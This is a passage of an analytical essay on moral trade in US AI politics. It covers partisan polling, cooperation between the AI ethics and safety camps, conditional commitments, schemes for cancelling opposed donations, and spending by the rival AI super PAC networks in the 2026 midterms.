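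Party differences are clearer when people have to choose between aims. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In a May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

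Some views have also shifted with the party in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2026, while among Democrats it rose from 54 to 74 percent. Republicans and Democrats used to distrust AI companies almost equally, at 60 and 59 percent, but by 2026 the figures were 53 and 65 percent.

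Politicians and campaign groups seem to be taking sides faster than voters. Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on X between January and mid-October. Democrats were uniting around criticism of AI, while Republicans were caught between worried voters and a president who supports the industry. Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action, a progressive group, warned politicians they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules.

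Leicht blames the rival election groups for turning many separate questions into "a binary for-or-against". Gage points out that a widely used tracker of campaign spending also sorts every group as either "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety", which hides the factions behind each label. If politicians continue to divide this way, they may lose trades that their voters' priorities would still allow. The split among Republicans leaves one opening. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, for example, is among the loudest supporters of state AI regulation, so Democrats have someone to bargain with across party lines.

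### Similar views and compatible views

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why people with similar values may gain less from trading with each other than people with different values. In their example, Annie and Bob both care above all about worship, but they worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Claudia could help pay for Annie's temple if Annie built it without clearing woodland. Annie and Bob can't make a similar deal because no single act of worship serves both gods.

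The safety camp has a similar problem in its split over Anthropic. Both sides put preventing catastrophe first, but a company can't both build a model and refrain from building it. In his ChinaTalk interview, Leicht describes a possible middle course in which developers would agree to a modest slowdown and shift some computing power from training new models to running existing ones. He thinks many companies and safety advocates are becoming more open to the idea. It would give each side only part of what it wants, and people who worry about jobs might dislike the extra use of existing models.

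Groups with very different values can sometimes each get nearly everything they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when the best use of those resources on one view is mostly worthless on the other. In their example, one group values only bliss and another values mainly wisdom. Each might get 50 percent of what it wants if they divide their resources equally and go their separate ways, but 90 percent if they build a shared society whose members are both blissful and wise.

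Such combinations aren't always possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt they will be common among people who each want as much as possible of one very specific thing, since anything that serves two such aims will probably serve each badly. Most demands in AI policy are less extreme. An inspector with access to a company's models could test them for both discrimination and dangerous abilities, and much of the cost would come from getting that access.

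### Bets and conditional commitments

All these trades depend on what people value. Disagreements about facts allow another kind of deal, in which each side agrees to something it expects to matter only if its own view of the facts is wrong.

The simplest version is a bet. Suppose a safety advocate thinks there is a 50 percent chance that, within three years, an AI system will be able to shut down a power grid without human help, and an accelerationist puts the chance at 5 percent. She agrees to pay him $20 if it doesn't happen, and he agrees to pay her $80 if it does. The bet is worth an average of $30 to her by her estimate (half of $80, minus half of $20) and $15 to him by his (95 percent of $20, minus 5 percent of $80).

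Winning money would do little for someone who fears a catastrophe, because she would collect it when it could help her least. She would get more from a conditional commitment, a rule that applies only if tests find a specified capability. The accelerationist could agree that if an independent test finds that a model can attack a power grid, developers must stop training more capable models until auditors approve their safeguards. In return, the person who fears a catastrophe would stop opposing faster permits for data centres.

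In this invented example, she gains 10 points from the halt if the capability appears, and he loses 10. She loses 3 points from the permits, and he gains 2.

| | Safety advocate (50% chance) | Accelerationist (5% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Halt if the capability appears | 0.5 × 10 = +5 | 0.05 × −10 = −0.5 |
| Faster permits now | −3 | +2 |
| Whole deal | +2 | +1.5 |

He accepts the conditional rule because he doesn't expect it to apply. He would refuse an immediate halt on the same terms, since he would lose 10 points for certain and gain only 2 from the permits.

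With these numbers, the deal works only because they disagree. She gains if she puts the chance above 30 percent, and he gains if he puts it below 20 percent. If they shared any forecast, at least one of them would refuse. A deal like this therefore has to be made early, because new evidence could bring their forecasts together and remove the reason for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect something similar among investors, who might trade less if very capable AI advisers made their expectations more alike.

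If the capability does appear, the accelerationist stands to lose 10 points in return for permits worth 2, and will be tempted to back out. But the same evidence might convince him that the danger is real, and then he would mind the halt less.

The bargain also depends on how reliable the test is. If the safety advocate thinks it has only an even chance of detecting the capability, her expected gain from the rule falls from 5 points to 2.5, which is less than she loses from the permits. That is why the gaps that the Institute for Security and Technology found in OpenAI's framework matter. A company that gets preemption at once and leaves the thresholds for later receives its side of the bargain before anyone knows what would trigger its own obligations.

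A trigger also needs a response that suits the danger. Leicht thinks US policy has focused too much on cyberattacks since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Giving defenders early access to such a model helps them fix weaknesses in their software before attackers can use the model. Early access to a model that can design new pathogens would help much less, because nobody could produce and stockpile vaccines against all of them in time.

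Conditional commitments help much less when people disagree about values. A rule that applies only when a model can attack a power grid does nothing for tenants whom a screening algorithm has wrongly rejected. To win over a campaigner who puts those tenants first, the safety advocate would have to offer something on housing.

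## Joint work by AI ethics and AI safety researchers

The AI safety camp, which fears catastrophe, and the AI ethics camp, which fights biased software, may not need a trade if the same policy would serve both. They could be allies without either giving anything up. Researchers have proposed such alliances for years, but the camps are better known for quarrelling.

The best-known quarrel began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced models for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's harms to society. These researchers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative risks and disregarded harm the industry was already doing.

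A year later, the mathematician Olle Häggström examined the dispute in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He expected to find each camp telling the other to step back, but nearly all such calls came from the ethics side. However, Häggström writes from the safety side, and that camp has little reason to ask the other to step back when its own warnings already lead the news.

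### Proposals for cooperation

The earliest of the main proposals, Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), would replace the division between the ethics and safety camps with one between people who want AI to benefit society and people who develop it for its intellectual interest. Most of both camps would then be on the same side. Baum suggests that they work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, to study technical problems that arise in any AI system, and to bring AI expertise into government. He prefers such projects because they require no compromise. He mentions quid pro quo, which politicians use, only as a fallback for when people disagree.

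Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that each camp could benefit from the other's work. People who worry about the distant future should care about today's policies and research, because these could affect long-term outcomes. People who work on immediate problems could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. Such cooperation resembles the two charities' swap of a car for a website, since each camp has expertise that the other lacks.

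The labels "near-term" and "long-term" can cause confusion. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, find that they combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. For example, today's algorithms might make inequality permanently worse, which would be a long-term effect of near-term technology. They also describe a dispute in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey showing that few experts expected it soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. The two actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to help, which a debate about dates could not settle. By 2024 Häggström wanted to drop the term "long-term", because many leading experts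 thought the decisive advance might come within the decade.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two camps cooperate without resolving their disagreement. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute looks hard to resolve and a practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

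Stix and Maas think the camps could reach such agreements on military AI, disinformation, the publication of research that others could misuse, and systems that watch or manipulate people. The ethics camp objects to the power that surveillance gives companies and officials now. The safety camp can support limits on surveillance too, because it fears that a future regime could use such tools to make its values permanent. Stix and Maas also expect a united front to have more influence. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists agreed on specific policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In the early 2000s, by contrast, a public feud among nanotechnology researchers reduced their field to a caricature.

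They admit that such agreements have weaknesses. Because the parties have not discussed their reasons, they may not know which future question will split them. An early agreement may also end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. And the parties may agree only on wording that commits nobody to anything, such as "Developers should act responsibly", rather than on a specific commitment, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

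### A truce or a shared principle

Stix and Maas compare their idea to the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral or religious doctrines support the same principles of justice for their own reasons. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. His example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either would have ended toleration once it was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, a side that gains power continues to tolerate the other because its own morality requires it.

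The two camps could support the same AI policy because each values it for its own reasons, or because supporting it gets them something else. Suppose the ethics camp wants outside audits because companies should answer to the people they affect, and the safety camp wants them because developers may miss dangerous abilities in their own models. Both will keep supporting audits whichever camp grows stronger. But if a safety group backs a rule against biased hiring software only to win votes for its own bill, it may lose interest once the bill passes. Most moral trades are closer to the second case. Paul gives up meat because Victoria gives to the poor, and he would eat it again if she stopped. An incompletely theorized agreement could be of either kind, and since the parties don't examine their reasons, they may not find out which until circumstances change.

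### How separate the two fields are

Two recent studies measured how separate the two fields are. The first, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between fields. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of same-field collaborations rose to 90.7 percent.

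The gap may be narrower than these figures imply. The study's keyword method classified 51 percent of authors with two or more papers as "mixed" because their work matched terms from both fields. The study reports that 73.5 percent of collaborations stay within safety and 68.2 percent within ethics. If there are only two categories of author, those two figures produce exactly the overall 83.1 percent, which suggests that the calculation left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side.

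The second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compares the topics of 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and research groups. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and matched each paper with up to three risks from a combined list of 116. Papers from each field often matched risks on the other field's list. The researchers highlight seven areas of overlap, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, missing data records, weak governance and malicious use.

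Even on these subjects, the two fields have somewhat different aims. Ethics researchers study explanations of AI decisions so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want to understand a model well enough to prevent failures. A method that serves one purpose may help with the other, but researchers who study the same subject may still disagree about policy. For instance, both fields study models that anyone can download, but researchers who value outside scrutiny may want more of these models, while those who fear misuse may want fewer.

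The study recommends that the two communities cooperate on shared problems, which it calls "bridging problems", rather than try to unite or reconcile their worldviews. The researchers do not think such attempts are mistaken, only that they would need sociological research of a different kind. They also accept that the fields will sometimes want mutually exclusive measures and will then have to negotiate. Moral trade would be useful in those negotiations in a way that joint research would not.

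The gap between the two fields may be narrowing over time. The study found that safety papers have been growing more similar to the average ethics paper, although the researchers caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

### Competition for attention and money

Having problems in common does not resolve the ethics camp's standing complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction. Häggström points out that publicity for one field could either take attention and money from the other or bring it more. Suppose, hypothetically, that the two fields split $100 million equally. If publicity raises safety's share to 70 percent and the total stays fixed, ethics drops from $50 million to $30 million. If the same publicity also doubles the total, ethics gets $60 million, even with its smaller share.

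The best evidence on the public's attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

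Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms rose too. In the second, people expected those harms to matter 0.42 points less out of ten, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the drop. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

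In these ratings, participants could give both kinds of harm a high score, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with a crowded calendar has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, similarly says that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

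There is less evidence about institutions. Häggström cites a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who tracked several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after that spring's open letters and found a substantial increase over the rest of the year. The letters may not have caused it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT could explain the surge in both investment in AI and fear about it. This possibility weakens the charge that talk of extinction created the hype. It equally weakens the inference that such talk helped the ethics camp, because ChatGPT could have drawn attention to every kind of AI risk at once.

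Safety groups that want public support for strict rules have their own reason to campaign on the present harms that concern the ethics camp. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested campaign messages, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. People become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health.

### Whether one camp would absorb the other

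An ethics researcher might see such a campaign as a takeover, and Baum's proposal gives some grounds for this suspicion. He expects that some people who join the effort to solve near-term problems will be persuaded to care about future generations and join the long-term camp. He regards this as a gain for both camps, but the ethics camp could reasonably regard it as recruitment. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* includes a related warning that groups that share conferences and committees can cite each other's concerns as cover while changing nothing in their own work.

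Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, makes a harsher version of the charge. According to Häggström, Torres traces the safety camp and the accelerationists to the same futurist movements. Torres predicts that once safety researchers believe they can make AI pursue its developers' goals, they will rejoin the accelerationists in the race to superintelligence. If so, their alliance with the ethics camp would have been what Rawls calls a modus vivendi.

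Häggström concedes that some facts fit this picture, since the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement about extinction risk and kept racing. He still thinks the ethics and safety camps are natural allies, because both want more caution and accelerationists want less. But in a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts in the ethics camp, joined the accelerationist Yann LeCun in arguing that AI poses no existential threat.

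The camps need not merge to cooperate. Stix and Maas want them to keep separate projects, and think the field is healthier with both. The German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch offers possible common ground. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to focus on who answers for AI rather than on hypothetical superintelligence. A safety group could accept accountability rules without asking AlgorithmWatch to change its mind about extinction. Whether the alliance would last is harder to judge until accelerationists offer the safety camp something valuable to leave it, such as federal safety rules in return for the preemption that the ethics camp opposes.

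### Safeguards that neither camp would fund alone

Even when both camps want the same safeguard, someone has to pay for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses moral public goods, which many people want for moral reasons but each has too little reason to fund alone, such as relieving poverty in distant countries. People want these goods to exist even if they get nothing from them, whereas ordinary public goods, such as street lighting, benefit the people who pay for them. The two kinds overlap, since someone may want to prevent human extinction both to stay alive and for the sake of future generations.

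Suppose each camp has $5 million to spend, either on its own projects or on an independent inspectorate that tests AI models for both discrimination and dangerous abilities. The safety camp thinks a dollar spent on the inspectorate does as much good as 70 cents spent on its own projects. The ethics camp puts the figure at 60 cents. Neither camp sees any value in the other's separate projects. The table shows how much good each camp thinks the combined spending does, measured in millions of dollars spent on its own projects.

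| Who pays for the inspectorate | Value to safety camp | Value to ethics camp |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Safety camp only | 3.5 | 8 |
| Ethics camp only | 8.5 | 3 |
| Both | 7 | 6 |

Both camps prefer the last row to the first. But each gets more by keeping its money for its own projects, whatever the other camp does, so without an agreement the inspectorate gets nothing even though both want it. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Forethought counts an agreement to pay together as a moral trade, because each party gives up spending it values more in exchange for spending that they all value.

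The possible gains from moral trade grow with the number of people who take part. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as their own simulations. Acting alone, they all choose the simulations. If they all switch, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, so the result is a thousand times better by everyone's standards.

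The agreement is also harder to secure when many donors are involved. Two camps can each promise to pay only if the other does. Thousands of donors could sign a similar contract, but if it requires every signature, one refusal ruins it. If it requires only 90 percent, each donor can refuse and hope that enough others will sign. Forethought modelled such contracts and found that, for groups of thousands to tens of millions, they usually fail unless the gains are enormous. Many people also give a fixed share of their money to good causes however much good each dollar does, so they may not give more even if others agree to match them.

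For these reasons Forethought prefers taxation, which requires everyone to contribute. A few large foundations might be able to fund an inspectorate by contract, but if the money had to come from the wider membership of both camps, it would probably have to be raised through taxes. Taxpayers who don't want an inspectorate, including many accelerationists, would then have to pay too, so the two camps would need either enough votes to overrule them or something to offer them in return.

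## Cancelling opposed political spending

Camps that struggle to fund a safeguard they both want may also be paying to defeat each other. Ord sees this as an opportunity for moral trade and gives the example of two colleagues. Rebecca opposes gun control and plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress. Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity that supports the bill. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will offset each other and suggests that they both give to the anti-poverty charity Oxfam instead. Each would rather spend their own $1,000 on the fight than give it to Oxfam, but each also prefers $2,000 for Oxfam to $1,000 for each side, so they make the deal.

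Two people with completely opposed views on guns can still make a pure moral trade if they both value some other cause.

### Unequal gifts and overconfident donors

The gifts don't have to be the same size. If Christopher planned to give $10,000, he and Rebecca could cancel $1,000 each, and he would still give $9,000 to gun control. If his charity achieved twice as much per dollar as hers, $500 of his money would offset $1,000 of hers.

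A deal is harder to reach when the two donors disagree about which charity is more effective. People who think their side has the better arguments will probably expect its campaigns to persuade more people. Ord considers a case where Rebecca and Christopher each believe their own side is twice as effective. In Rebecca's view, Christopher's $1,000 undoes only $500 of her own $1,000, so without a deal the two gifts together are worth $500 to gun rights. With a deal, Oxfam gets $2,000, so she should accept if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights. The same calculation applies to Christopher.

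More generally, suppose each donor thinks their own side is *k* times as effective as the other. Without a deal, each expects the two gifts to be worth 1,000 × (1 − 1/*k*) dollars to their own cause. Each should accept the deal if a dollar for Oxfam is worth more than ½ × (1 − 1/*k*) of a dollar for that cause. This threshold is zero when *k* is 1 and 45 cents when *k* is 10. It never exceeds 50 cents, because even a donor who thinks the other side's money has no effect can turn $1,000 for their own cause into $2,000 for Oxfam.

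Ord also suggests letting donors set their own terms. Someone might pledge up to $6,000 to a charity but agree to cancel each dollar against 80 cents pledged to the opposing charity. A website could match compatible offers, much as a stock exchange does, and donors who demanded too favorable a rate would go unmatched. He admits that opposed campaigns can have effects both sides care about, such as a better-informed public or a more partisan one, but he expects these effects to be small compared with the good a well-chosen charity could do.

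### RePledge

In 2012 Eric Zolt, a tax law professor at UCLA, tried to create a market of this kind for the US presidential election. Users of his website, RePledge, would pay in a donation, name the party they supported and choose an alternative charity. If Democrats paid in $5 million and Republicans $4 million, for example, the site would send $8 million to the charities and $1 million to the Democrats. Because the site would collect the money first, donors could not go back on a promise to redirect it, although they could still have given their party more money separately.

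RePledge never cancelled any donations. Ord presumes that the obstacle was legal. Zolt had asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, but the commissioners split 3–3 and gave no clear answer. According to Pelc, the commission eventually approved the platform, but Zolt ran out of money. Zolt estimated that the platform would cost $2 million, mostly for a system to take credit-card payments. The accounts conflict on what the commission decided. Legal doubt may also have made the money harder to raise, though neither Ord nor Pelc suggests this.

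Voters had already made similar trades with their votes. In the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair matched people in different states. In 2000, a supporter of the Green candidate Ralph Nader in a swing state could vote for the Democrat Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the result, and Nader still got one towards the 5 percent he needed for federal funding at the next election. Thousands of people used these sites, although some sites closed because their owners feared prosecution. A federal appeals court later ruled that the First Amendment protects such swaps if they are honest and involve no money.

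Election law is less of an obstacle when the money isn't for an election. Ord knows of nothing to stop someone from setting up a site to cancel donations to opposed advocacy groups. In AI politics, such a site could match donations to a group that lobbies for safety rules with donations to one that lobbies against them, but it could not cancel contributions to a super PAC.

### The temptation to cheat

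Pelc studies the same kind of bargain between supporters of the two main US parties, whose candidates and allied groups raised $2.75 billion for the 2024 presidential election. He notes that people often donate in response to donations to the other side, and that the parties exploit this to raise more money.

In his model, a Democrat and a Republican each have $100. Each decides how much to give to their own party, and the rest goes to the conservation of public parks. If the Democrat gives *D* dollars to her party and the Republican gives *R* dollars to his, her score is

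*U* = γ*D* − γ*R* + α(200 − *D* − *R*).

Here γ is her ideological intensity, or how much a dollar of party money matters to her, whichever party receives it. α is the value she puts on a dollar for the parks. The Republican's score has the same form, with his own γ.

The table gives the Democrat's score when each donor either donates or redirects the full $100. The last two columns give the scores for a moderate and a strong partisan who both value the parks at α = 0.5.

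| Democrat | Republican | Democrat's score | If γ = 2 | If γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donates | Donates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirects | Redirects | 200α | 100 | 100 |
| Donates | Redirects | 100γ + 100α | 250 | 550 |
| Redirects | Donates | 100α − 100γ | −150 | −450 |

When γ is greater than α for both of them, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by donating to their own party, whatever the other does, but both prefer the second row to the first. When γ is less than α, the Democrat would give her money to the parks anyway, so she has no party donation to trade. Anyone who would donate to their party without a trade therefore also has a reason to cheat on one.

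A deal that both must keep is worth 200α to the Democrat, however partisan she is. A strong partisan loses more by withholding her own $100, but she also gains more from stopping the Republican's $100, and the two differences cancel. Only her incentive to cheat depends on γ. If she makes her political donation after the Republican has redirected his money, she gains an extra 100(γ − α), which is 150 points for the moderate and 450 for the strong partisan.

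Pelc instead predicts from the model that strong partisans will find the trade less attractive and that people will be keener to trade when their opponent is more committed. Neither prediction follows from these scores if the deal is binding. The Republican's γ does not appear in the Democrat's score. If the deal isn't binding, a committed Republican is a worse partner for her, since he has more to gain by cheating.

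Distrust would make the prediction about strong partisans correct. Suppose the Democrat intends to keep her promise but thinks the Republican will keep his with a probability of only *q*. The deal is then worth making only if γ/α is less than (1 + *q*)/(1 − *q*). If she is 90 percent sure of him, she can care up to 19 times as much about party money as about the parks and still accept. If she thinks he is as likely to cheat as not, the limit falls to 3 times as much.

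Overconfidence would have a similar effect. If the Democrat thinks her party uses money twice as well as his, the default is worth 50γ to her instead of 0, and her gain from the deal shrinks to 200α − 50γ. A strong partisan then gives up more by accepting, and she should accept only if α is more than a quarter of γ, the condition Ord found for Rebecca and Christopher.

### Whether people would accept

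Pelc tested people's willingness to make such deals in two survey experiments in 2024. In the first, 2,244 Americans imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and met someone who had $100 for the opposing cause. A mutual friend suggested that they both give the money to a charity the respondent liked, such as a children's hospital or an animal shelter. The deal was accepted by 86.2 percent of the half whose causes were the Democratic and Republican sides, and by 73 percent of the half whose causes were the two sides of the abortion debate.

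In the second experiment, Pelc tried to make the deal less appealing. He surveyed 2,139 self-described Democrats and Republicans between 1 and 4 November, in the last days of the presidential campaign. He changed the charity to a programme to conserve public parks, which he expected fewer people to feel strongly about. Just over 83 percent still accepted the deal, including 78 percent of strong partisans and 88 percent of moderates.

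The opponent's commitment made no clear difference to acceptance, which was 82 percent when Pelc described the other person as a moderate and 83 percent when he described them as strongly committed. He suggests that people gain more by stopping a committed opponent but also dislike dealing with one, and that these two effects may have cancelled out. A simpler explanation is that, under his own scoring formula, the opponent's intensity doesn't affect what a binding deal is worth.

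People's reservations depended on the subject. Pelc asked everyone in the first experiment to choose the main reason they might think twice.

| Main concern | Party deal | Abortion deal |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
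| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust was the most common single concern in both cases. But the two objections of principle together made up 29 percent of answers about abortion, more than distrust did, and better guarantees would not satisfy the people who raised them.

Pelc also told some respondents about logrolling, expecting that a familiar example from Congress would make moral trade seem normal. Instead, it made them less willing to accept such a trade. The drop was larger among people who put moral duties before consequences, and disappeared among those who put consequences first. Respondents may simply dislike how Congress works. Either way, politicians who want public support for a bargain over AI would probably do better not to present it as a trade of votes.

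These high acceptance rates are weak evidence about real donors. The $100 was imaginary, nobody could cheat, and most respondents may never have planned to give to a party. Under the model, someone who cares more about a children's hospital than about either party would give to the hospital without any deal. Pelc's respondents could not choose this, because the only alternative to the deal was for both people to fund their own side. Some of the 86 percent may therefore have accepted because they preferred hospitals to politics. The 78 percent among strong partisans is a better guide to what donors might do, but it also comes from a hypothetical question.

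The experiments also leave it unclear whether a deal improves relations. In an early draft from January 2025, Pelc compared people's tolerance of the other party before and after they learned that their opponent had agreed to the trade. Tolerance was slightly higher afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant, and he concluded that the results did not show that trade brings opponents closer. In the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization* suggests more optimistically that trade may itself reduce polarisation. That version still uses two experiments with 4,300 people, so the change probably comes from new analysis rather than new respondents.

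### Sacred values

Pelc links the reaction against logrolling to research on sacred values, which people refuse to exchange for money or other ordinary goods. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator choosing whether to pay for a child's liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought badly of him if he refused the transplant. Even if he saved the child, they thought less of him if he took a long time to decide. But when he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him if he took a long time. People accept a painful choice between two sacred values, but they resent someone who even considers weighing a life against a budget.

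In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real conflict. They presented Jewish settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students with hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required the respondent's own side to give up something many of its members held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Among people who refused on principle to give it up, adding a material benefit increased anger and support for violence. Their opposition softened when the deal also required the other side to give up something it held sacred. A material benefit made the deal more acceptable to people who did not hold the value sacred.

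These results suggest that the form of a cancellation matters as well as its value. Suppose an investor in AI companies offered a safety group $10 million for research if it stopped supporting candidates. Members who believe they are trying to prevent human extinction might well see the offer as a bribe. They might more easily accept a deal in which both sides withdrew money from the same race, since each would be giving up part of its own campaign. Ord suggests reducing this discomfort with a virtual currency that people could spend only on moral services, so that no one would have to put a cash price on a conviction.

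### The AI super PACs of 2026

Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. Accelerationists backed Leading the Future, and Public First launched a few months later to counter it. By late March, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given Leading the Future's main committee $75 million of the $75.5 million it had raised, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Public First relied heavily on Anthropic for funding. A handful of people could therefore have agreed to a truce, whereas other contracts between donors are fragile because they need thousands of signatures.

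*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. The $250 million total in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. Neither figure covers state elections, but *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) found that both sides of the AI debate were active there too.

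Some of the main contests were:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
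| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

The New York and South Carolina figures come from Stan, and the rest come from White. White gives a lower figure for the South Carolina spending, nearly $4.1 million.

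Leading the Future did badly in the close races, but Public First also lost some. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. Democrats took control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' anger about data centres with helping them in key races. Much of this might have happened without any spending by AI groups.

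### How much of the money offset

New York's 12th District comes closest to the case of Rebecca and Christopher. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. If the two networks had cancelled their spending dollar for dollar, each would have saved $8.1 million, and Public First would have had about $6.9 million left to spend on him. The combined savings of $16.2 million would have been about a fifth of the $79 million total.

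*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' total spending on Bores at $21.3 million, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts it at $27 million. Even if the $27 million had been split evenly between the two sides, it would have been only about a third of all AI spending on federal races.

North Carolina adds at most another $1 million in offsetting spending, if Leading the Future's support for Buckhout in the primary counts as offsetting Guardrails Alliance's later spending against her. A deal there would have needed a different partner because Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, is not part of Public First.

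Elsewhere the networks mostly avoided each other. After the New York primary, CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won. The networks could not both have had such records if they had often backed rival candidates. A mid-year count by Citation Needed, White's publication, also suggests that they rarely opposed each other. Leading the Future had by then spent $24.7 million. About $8 million of that went on attacking candidates, roughly what it spent against Bores alone, and the rest went on supporting candidates it favored.

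Spending in different districts can still offset in Congress if one network helps elect an opponent of regulation in Texas and the other helps elect a supporter in Utah, because their votes can cancel out. But this happens only if the money changes who wins. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

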